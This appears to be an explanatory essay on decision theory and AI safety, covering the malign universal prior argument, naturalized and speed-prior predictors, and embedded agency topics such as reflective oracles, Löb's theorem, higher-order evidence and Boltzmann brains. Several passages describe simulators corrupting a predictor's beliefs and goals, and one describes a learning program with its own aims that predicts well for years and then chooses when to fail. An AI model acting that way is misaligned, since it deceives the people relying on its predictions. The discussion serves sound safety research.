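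Wyeth was at first sceptical of the argument. He reasoned that if the universal prior is the right way to form beliefs and it gives weight to simulators, then we should too, and nobody has been attacked. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers at a conference. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, but the predictor doesn't assume this, so it would assign a low probability to "running inside of a robot". Its description of our universe must include bits that we would take for granted. The Adversaria hypothesis can leave most of them out, because Adversaria's people care only about planets with decision-makers. Wyeth compares this to someone who finds it so unlikely that he is a thinking being and not a rock that he infers a thinking creator who wanted company.

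He now considers the argument coherent but thinks it asks a lot of Adversaria:

- Intelligent life has to evolve there. If the program had to describe intelligence directly, it would be shorter to point straight at the predictor in Predictoria.
- Life probably has to evolve early. Naming one step in a history of 10⁶⁰ steps can take about 200 bits.
- The inhabitants have to care greatly about influencing other possible worlds, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake, and they need plenty of computing power.
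- They may have to coordinate with similar civilisations elsewhere, though none of them can compute the universal prior and so they may find one another hard to predict.
- Predictoria has to be computable, and preferably simple, yet able to reason about Adversaria.

Even if all this holds, Wyeth expects Adversaria to have no drastic advantage at the start and to lose weight over time. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

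### Putting numbers on it

One sceptic tried to refute the argument by estimating the lengths and ended up accepting it. The figures below are very rough and assume that the pointer must pick out one branch of a universe that quantum events constantly split.

| Part of the program | Physical explanation | Strangers' explanation, if only you ever consult the prior | Strangers' explanation, if everyone like you consults it |
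|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of a universe | A few hundred bits | A few hundred | A few hundred |
| Reading out the data | A few thousand, for a simple computer | Similar, perhaps fewer | Similar, perhaps fewer |
| Picking out your record | Perhaps 100 million or more | A few hundred, to name your universe | As many as the physical explanation, plus a few hundred |

On these figures, the strangers win by an enormous factor if only you ever use the predictor, but fall slightly behind if everyone like you uses it. The first person to consult it about a decision that affects the whole world would be the most exposed.

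The result depends heavily on the quantum branches. Without them, you could specify any region in the observable universe, down to the smallest length physicists consider meaningful, in about 615 bits, and any moment so far in about 200. The pointer would be about 800 bits long, and the strangers' advantage would shrink from 100 million bits to perhaps 500. An error in the estimate of a few thousand bits for reading out the data could easily reverse that advantage.

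Another critic compared the strangers with a different rival, a short program that makes the anthropic update itself. It picks out the records that people feed to predictors before important decisions, and contains nobody who plans to lie. The critic's best guess for this program was 30 bits. For the strangers it was 96, made up as follows:

| What the strangers' program requires | Bits |
|---|---|
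| Reasoning life emerges | 18 |
| The program prints nothing before then | 18 |
| The strangers guess correctly how to control its output | 40 |
| They decide to imitate important records | 15 |
| They decide to lie at the right moment | 5 |

A difference of 66 bits gives the honest program about 7 × 10¹⁹ times as much weight. But the critic thought further reflection could easily change the figure of 40 to anything between 18 and 150. Christiano disputed the comparison itself, because he expected a program looking for whatever message the strangers found easiest to leave to be shorter than one looking for important decisions. Every extra bit halves a program's weight, and these estimates are uncertain by at least dozens of bits, so they cannot show which explanation would get more weight.

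### Understanding the predictor without running it

Another objection is that Adversaria's people live inside a program, so they cannot compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They could study a computable procedure that resembles it. But if this procedure is thorough enough to run the program that contains them, simulating it in full means simulating themselves, and more slowly than they live. If the simulation runs at a thousandth of their own speed, an event from their year 1,000 appears in it no earlier than year 1,000,000. By the time they see the procedure read their message, they will have written it long ago and cannot change it.

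The argument therefore works only if the strangers can understand the predictor with much less computation than it takes to run it. Its defenders reply that such understanding is common. For example, an expert on a panel of ten can guess what makes a government trust one adviser more than another without building a copy of the government.

The comparison makes it plausible that the strangers could win the predictor's trust. It gives less reason to think they could choose a lie that serves their aims, because they would have to foresee what people in another world will do with it, perhaps over a very long time. If a world somehow does contain an exact universal predictor, the strangers could instead simulate that world up to the first question and then follow each possible answer separately. This adds one bit to their program for every bit of the answer, but the physical explanation grows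 by the same amount, since no program can generally compress the answers.

### A predictor that knows it is in the world

If the trouble comes from an inference the predictor cannot make, the obvious remedy is a predictor that can make it. Jessica Taylor considers this remedy in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. Her "naturalized" predictor represents itself as a physical object and bases its prediction on what usually comes next for all the predictors in the universe that receive the record x.

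Taylor thinks this removes the original problem but creates another. Aliens could guess which records people will use, build large numbers of naturalized predictors, and feed each one x followed by a message of their own. If they build 999 for every genuine one, a predictor that counts them all equally should be 99.9 per cent sure that the aliens' message comes next. Being able to tell simulations from reality would not help, because the aliens could use real planets as "zoos" where nanobots control what the people living there do.

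Taylor then asks whether the predictor could give more weight to copies whose decisions matter more, since a natural Earth can affect far more of the universe than a zoo can. But someone has to define importance before the predictor has learned anything about the universe, and aliens could exploit any error in the definition. For example, they could give the zoos access to a region that the definition wrongly treats as valuable. Taylor is pessimistic about getting the definition right.

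A commenter replied that such a formula is unnecessary, because an agent with the right goals would already act as if it were on the real Earth, like the man in Vassar's remark who believes he is Napoleon. The commenter accepted that this leaves the problem of giving the agent the right goals. If it learns them by predicting a human teacher, aliens who can corrupt its predictions can also corrupt its goals.

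Limiting computation seems more promising, since the universal prior ignores running time and a whole universe takes a very long time to run. A speed prior penalises slow programs as well as long ones. One version adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, which means about 100 extra bits for a program that takes 10³⁰ steps and about 40 for one that takes 10¹² steps. Taylor still doubts that this is enough, because a hypothesis can include a compact, efficient reasoner that infers from general principles that Earth is probably in a zoo, without simulating the surrounding universe. Another commenter asked how this reasoner could know what the aliens would say without simulating them. If it couldn't, the speed prior would give more protection than Taylor expects, but even a rough guess at the aliens' wishes might shift some predictions.

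Other people have suggested choosing the programming language based on very precise historical details, so that the strangers would have to simulate that history to know which version of the prior to target. This helps only if simulating the history is hard for them.

### Is the universal prior to blame?

Taylor's aliens do not rely on the universal prior, and Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, says that Christiano's argument does not need it either. He imagines an honest, superintelligent Oracle. Humans in a dispute with aliens ask it whether, ten years from now, their president will approve of having gone to war or of having given in. The Oracle has read Bostrom's simulation argument and concludes that it is probably in a simulation that takes little computing power, run by someone who wants to influence Oracles like it. It works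 out that most simulators would share the aliens' values and would show it an approving president only if it advised giving in.

Suppose the Oracle is 99 per cent sure that it is in such a simulation, and the decision matters a million times more in the real world:

| Decision | Chance of approval in the real world | Chance of approval in the simulation | Oracle's answer | Chances of approval weighted by what is at stake |
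|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 90% | 0% | 0.9% | 9,000 |
| Give in | 20% | 100% | 99.2% | About 2,001 |

The Oracle's answers favour giving in, although war is the better choice once the stakes are included. Matolcsi thinks the humans' main mistake was to ask for a probability when they cared about expected value. The humans may also disagree with the Oracle about the probability. There is little need to simulate a farmer on a distant planet in detail to fool an Oracle, so a farmer who finds himself thinking has good reason to doubt that he is in such a simulation.

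On this view, the universal prior only gives a way to weight observers when there are infinitely many of them. Matolcsi's simulators get more weight because they run many simulations, while Christiano's get more weight because their simulation has a short description.

Matolcsi shows that a predictor can go wrong in this way without the universal prior. But his Oracle knows that someone built and consulted it, and it makes an inference about simulators that we could make too. Wyeth argues that the universal prior adds its own mistake, because it penalizes the physical explanation for information we already have. Correcting that mistake would remove one of the strangers' advantages but would not solve the problem Matolcsi describes. His solution, weighting by the stakes, also requires knowing them, which is where Taylor got stuck.

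Some commenters on Wyeth's post think the fault lies in the agent's decision theory. An agent could refuse to do what such simulators want, on the grounds that they simulate only agents who would comply. This resembles never giving in to threats from someone who can predict you. Others replied that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and that corrupted beliefs would look to it like facts about the world.

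### Predictors that someone could build

Nobody can run the exact universal prior, so nobody will face Christiano's problem in its original form. A computable version might consider only programs up to a certain length that finish within a certain time. A commenter on Wyeth's post points out that there is a similar limit on how much worse this version's predictions can be than those of any efficient program it considers.

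Another commenter objects that the time limit would exclude our own universe, which takes too long to simulate. The remaining programs would then be shortcuts rather than descriptions of the world. One of them might be a learning program with aims of its own, which could predict well for years and then choose when to fail. That failure would stay within the limit on errors and would not depend on strangers in other universes.

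The guarantees also weaken because, as Neth shows, computable approximations to the universal prior do not always converge with one another, so two people who each build one may go on disagreeing however much data they share. Defenders of the universal prior say that its dependence on an arbitrary programming language stops mattering with enough data, but this defence does not always extend to the approximations. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* treats today's language models as approximations of this kind, but resembling the universal prior does not by itself give a model the prior's guarantees or its vulnerability.

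Some defenders of the malign-prior argument think it would apply to any predictor that prefers simple explanations, forms hypotheses about its own inputs rather than the world as a whole, and is clever enough to work out what simulators elsewhere would want. A predictor of modest ability could not do the last of these. One defender also concedes that the problem is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because a predictor whose hypotheses contain reasoners much cleverer than itself is using its computing power poorly, and its builders would want to fix that anyway.

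## Can a bounded agent reason correctly about which kind of agent it is?

A predictor that goes wrong by leaving itself out of its picture of the world can't easily fix this by putting itself in. Demski and Garrabrant show why by comparing Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into pictures, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of her own environment, so her future choices and the reliability of her brain are also facts about the world.

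Emmy might ask what procedure she follows, what it will choose, how often her reasoning is right, or whether she lives in a world where reasoning works at all. Each question needs a different kind of evidence, and there may be none for the last one.

### Knowing what you will choose

Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed payoff of ½ and a gamble. The gamble pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this same problem, picks the guaranteed ½, and nothing otherwise. Oesterheld and colleagues call this the simplified adversarial offer.

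No deterministic agent facing this choice can know every logical fact, including what its own program will do, and always take the better option. If it knows it will take the sure ½, the gamble is worth 1, so it takes the gamble. If it knows it will take the gamble, the gamble is worth nothing, so it takes the sure ½. Either way, it does the opposite of what it knows it will do, which is a contradiction. More computing power would not help, because the contradiction comes from assuming that the agent already knows everything computing could tell it.

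A boundedly rational inductive agent, which learns only from the rewards it receives, avoids the contradiction. If it faces the same offer every round, its average reward must eventually reach at least ½, for the same reason that it had to earn at least the sure amount in the bet on pi. The gamble pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the share of rounds in which the agent gambles instead of taking the sure ½ must shrink toward zero.

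The agent does not consider what the gamble would have paid. Many other learning methods do, because they try to minimise regret, the difference between what the agent earned and what it would have earned by always taking the same option. A deterministic agent that takes the sure ½ in half the rounds earns ¼ per round on average. Always taking either option against the same payoffs would have earned ½, so its regret is ¼. If it always takes the sure ½, it earns ½ per round, but its regret rises to ½ because the gamble would have paid 1 every time. Minimising regret would therefore halve its income, which is one reason Oesterheld and colleagues reject it as a standard of rationality.

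The offer is a simplified version of one that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer devised to take money from causal decision theorists. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would leave, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. She can't have predicted that he would buy both, so at least one box contains $3, and he must give at least one of them a 50 per cent chance or more of containing it. A causal reasoner therefore values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. But the box he buys contains the money only a quarter of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average.

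Knowing your own choice can also lead you astray when nobody is trying to predict you. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take $5 or $10 and knows its own source code. It spends some time looking for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". The agent then goes wrong as follows:

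1. If there were a proof of P, the agent would find it and take the $5.
2. P would then be true. The agent would get $5, and in logic any statement of the form "if I take the $10, …" is true if the agent does not take the $10.
3. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove that this is so.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, anyone who can prove that a proof of P would make P true can also prove P.
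5. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

This happens only if the agent searches for long enough. An agent that stopped sooner would take the $10, so extra thinking does harm here. P is true but useless as advice, since its second half is true only because the agent never takes the $10. Using probabilities does not avoid the problem. If the agent is certain that it will not take the $10, calculating the expected payoff of taking it means dividing zero by zero.

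An agent can therefore know what rule it follows, but it should not treat its choice as settled before it has made it.

### Modelling an equal

Emmy may also need to predict agents that are as clever as she is and are trying to predict her. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that game theory usually avoids this problem by listing the players separately from the rest of the world, although real players are no more special than rocks or clouds. If we instead treat the players and their surroundings as ordinary computer programs, one program can do the opposite of whatever another predicts, so the prediction cannot be correct.

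One proposal gives every program access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. For example, a program can query the oracle on whether the probability that some program prints 1 is greater than 0.3. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above 0.3 and no if it is below, but may answer at random if it is exactly 0.3.

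Allowing the oracle to answer some questions at random prevents contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself is more likely than not to print 1, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always gave the same answer. But if it tosses a fair coin, the program prints 1 exactly half the time, which is the one case in which the oracle may answer at random.

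Randomness can make the simplified adversarial offer consistent too. Suppose the payoff depends on a separate run of the agent's program with fresh coin tosses. If the agent takes the sure ½ half the time, the gamble is also worth ½ on average, so the agent can know the odds of its own choice and have no reason to change them.

Reflective oracles also help with the "grain of truth" problem in game theory. A player who starts with a list of strategies an opponent might use can learn to predict the opponent only if the list includes the opponent's actual strategy. But the player's best reply to that list may be missing from the opponent's own list. If the opponent adds it, the opponent's best reply may change to a strategy missing from the player's list, and so on.

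*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a small class of strategies that avoids this. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each strategy cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. Whatever mixture of these strategies you expect the other player to use, one of them is a best reply, so you never need a strategy outside the class. But the class includes very few of the ways someone might play.

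Their main result applies to a much larger class, all the strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can follow. This includes every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the class itself. Players who start with such beliefs and repeatedly play a known game come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Players who do not know the game have to explore more, for example by picking a hypothesis at random, with probabilities that match their current beliefs, and acting on it for a while. Wyeth and colleagues show that players who do this also approach an equilibrium, even if they do not know at first that other players exist.

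Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a computer can produce a series of guesses that approaches the oracle's behaviour. However, nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. The universal prior has a similar limitation, except that its approximations only rise, while guesses about the oracle can move up or down.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will see. Each hypothesis is a program for a whole universe that includes the agent. The agent treats an act it is considering as evidence about which universe it is in, and so about what similar agents will do. It can therefore cooperate with an identical copy where a causal reasoner would defect. The universal prior also gives more weight to universes that contain similar agents, because part of the same description can be used for both.

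An agent can be right about its place in such a scheme and still behave badly. Suppose it always turns left, and believes it would turn right only in a universe where turning right leads to disaster. It never turns right, so it never discovers its mistake. For any deterministic policy in any environment, some beliefs like these make the policy look best. Forcing the agent to experiment would expose the mistake, but experimenting can be fatal.

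A bounded agent cannot use these constructions directly. Suppose its hypotheses are a million programs, and it runs each for 1,000 steps. The agent then needs about a billion steps, so none of the programs can run the agent within its 1,000 steps. To include itself, the agent would need hypotheses that predict the result of a long calculation using a much shorter one, and reflective oracles do not provide a way to do that.

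The theory also assumes that every agent consults the same oracle, which in effect makes their predictions agree in advance. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for human players, but they think it is reasonable for an agent predicting itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture. Strangers need some other way to reach agreement, and they may not reach it.

### How far to trust your own reasoning

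An agent that knows exactly what procedure it follows may still not know how well the procedure works. Suppose you have answered a yes-or-no question, and you think you are equally likely to be a reliable reasoner, who is right 90 per cent of the time, or an unreliable one, who is right 50 per cent of the time. Your confidence in your answer should then be ½ × 90 + ½ × 50 = 70 per cent.

Philosophers call evidence about the quality of your own reasoning higher-order evidence. In an often-discussed case from Adam Elga, a pilot works out that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airfield. She then learns that at her altitude she may be short of oxygen, which impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. Should she become less confident that she has enough fuel, even though what she learned is not evidence about the fuel itself?

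David Christensen and others argue that someone who has good reason to doubt her own calculation should be less confident in the result. Their opponents answer that if she calculated correctly, the figures still support her conclusion as strongly as before. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that such a person can still know the answer, even though ignoring such reasons for doubt is a bad habit.

Miriam Schoenfield distinguishes the plan that would give the most accurate beliefs if people carried it out perfectly from the plan that would do so if people adopted it and did their best to follow it. This distinction explains much of the disagreement. Suppose the figures settle the question and half of all pilots in this situation are impaired, so 70 per cent get the sum right. Pilots who perfectly carried out the plan "be certain of whatever the figures show" would never make an error. But in practice,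 pilots who adopt it become certain of whatever they think the figures show, so 30 per cent become certain of something false.

Pilots who are certain of their answer but wrong 30 per cent of the time have an average squared error of 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. If they held the same answer with 70 per cent confidence, their error would fall to 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A bounded agent can only adopt a plan and try to follow it, so it has good reason to prefer the plan of holding 70 per cent confidence. Russell and Subramanian's standard similarly judges a program by how well it does on the machine that has to run it.

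But the agent has to use the same faculty to estimate its odds of being reliable. David Hume thought this kind of doubt would destroy all confidence if we followed it strictly. In the example, the first doubt moves the agent from 90 to 70 per cent, halfway to 50. If each further doubt about the previous one also moves it halfway, its confidence falls to 60, then 55, and approaches 50, where it has no opinion either way.

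Further doubts need not have this effect. Hume's regress requires every new doubt to lower your estimate of your own reliability, but that estimate can be too low as well as too high. Suppose you think the chance that you are reliable is equally likely to be 30 or 70 per cent. The right confidence in your conclusion would be 62 per cent in the first case and 78 per cent in the second, and the average is still 70 per cent.

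You could also ask yourself whether you are reliable. Suppose you answer that question as accurately as any other, so you would correctly answer yes 90 per cent of the time if you were reliable, and mistakenly answer yes half the time if you were not. A yes would then raise the chance that you are reliable from 50 to about 64 per cent, and your confidence in the conclusion to about 76 per cent. But if unreliable reasoners are overconfident and also answer yes 90 per cent of the time, your answer gives you no evidence about whether you are reliable.

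Outside feedback is much more informative. If someone else marks ten of your answers and nine are right, the chance that you are reliable rises to about 97.5 per cent, and the chance that your next conclusion is right is about 89 per cent. This works only if the marked questions resemble the one you care about.

### Trusting your later selves

A bounded agent often has to leave a decision to its later self because it has no time to finish thinking now. Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts its later self if it would not modify that self given the chance. A useful theory of this trust must allow for cases where the earlier self cannot predict the later self's choice, since an earlier self that could predict the choice could make it now.

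Earlier work on this problem considered agents that act only on what they can prove. By Löb's theorem, if such an agent could prove that everything its later self proves is true, it could prove every statement, including false ones. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and Demski and colleagues build on his observation.

The agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, as described earlier, but it hardly has to trust a later self, since it has already chosen everything. Demski and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about the version of updateless decision theory that chooses one response at a time. It too never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that:

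- Each modification fixes only one response, and cannot trigger further modifications.
- Forcing a response is worth exactly as much as if the later self would have given that response anyway.
- The agent knows that its later self will choose whatever has the highest expected utility, though not what that will be.
- The agent is sure that the later self's best choice will fit with its own best choice now.
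- The agent expects that choice to be worth at least as much as the best combination it could pick now.

The last condition is very demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found the move. This is also where doubts about reliability come back in. Suppose again that act A is worth 10, and that further thought would show B to be worth either 14 (with probability ¼) or 6 (with probability ¾). A later self that always picks the better act would get 11 on average, and one that always picked the worse act would get 7. If it picks the wrong act with probability e, it gets 11 − 4e. You should therefore leave the choice to your later self only if it makes mistakes less than a quarter of the time:

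| How often the later self is right | Average value of leaving it the choice | Value of taking A now |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.6 | 10 |
| 70% | 9.8 | 10 |
| 50% | 9 | 10 |

Someone who is 70 per cent sure of their own conclusions should take A now, but a more reliable reasoner should wait. Thinking for longer therefore doesn't always make a later self more trustworthy.

Experience can help an agent learn how well its later selves choose, but not whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it never reaches a time when all the consequences are known. The second theorem also requires the agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and the known method for doing this consistently is not computationally feasible. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a modified form of logical induction would give a more realistic result, but they have not proved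 such a result.

### Minds made by chance

All these ways of checking an agent's reasoning assume that its memories come from real events. Some theories of the universe put that in doubt. If the universe lasts forever and never cools completely, random motion will occasionally bring particles together into a working brain with false memories of a life. Cosmologists call this a Boltzmann brain, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Each one is extremely improbable and lasts only a moment, but in unlimited time they could vastly outnumber people who evolved.

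Suppose two theories start at even odds. On the first, there is only one mind, an ordinary one with your experiences. The second adds a million Boltzmann brains with exactly your experiences and 10³⁰ with jumbled ones. How worried you should be depends on how you count observers:

| Assumption | Probability of the second theory | Probability that you are a Boltzmann brain |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
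| SSA, counting only minds with your exact experiences | 50% | About 50% |
| SSA, counting all minds | About 1 in 10²⁴ | About 1 in 10²⁴ |

In the last row, your orderly experiences are strong evidence against the second theory, since almost all the minds it predicts have jumbled experiences. But this conclusion depends on including those minds in your reference class, as with the chimpanzees earlier.

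The physicist Sean Carroll's argument doesn't depend on how we count observers. You accept a theory of the universe because of what you remember about telescopes and physics. If the theory implies that nearly everyone with your memories is a Boltzmann brain, you should conclude that you are probably one. But a Boltzmann brain's memories of telescopes don't record real observations, so you would lose your reason for accepting the theory. Carroll calls such theories "cognitively unstable" because they cannot be both true and justifiably believed, and he thinks we should reject them.

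One reply is that a belief can undermine its own support and still be true. Suppose you read on a label that the pill you have just taken makes people misread labels. If that is true, you can't trust what you read, but this doesn't show that the pill is harmless. You should go back to what you thought about such pills before you read the label. Likewise, Carroll's argument shows that physics cannot give you good reason to be confident that you are a Boltzmann brain, but it doesn't show that you are not one.

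Carroll's defenders can answer that the cases differ because you have other evidence about pills, whereas if you are a Boltzmann brain, none of your evidence is any good, including whatever led you to think that such brains are possible. You could not even trust your memory of having followed the argument. This is a strong reason not to base any conclusions on the hypothesis, but it isn't evidence against it. Someone who sets the hypothesis aside is assuming that their reasoning works, and any argument for that assumption would have to make the same assumption.

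The possibility that you are a simulated person undermines your reasoning less than the possibility that you are a Boltzmann brain, because a simulated person might still reason well and learn from experience. A Boltzmann brain would not last long enough to carry out a decision, so you lose nothing by acting as though you are an ordinary person. That is a reason to act as though you are one, but it does not make it less likely that you are a Boltzmann brain.

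A bounded agent can therefore know the rule it follows, and it can learn how often it is right about questions whose answers someone else can check. It cannot always know what it will choose before it chooses, and it has to assume that it lives in a world where reasoning works. Usually no one can check an agent's judgment of a decisive consideration, so the agent has the least evidence about its own reliability on the questions where a mistake would do the most harm.
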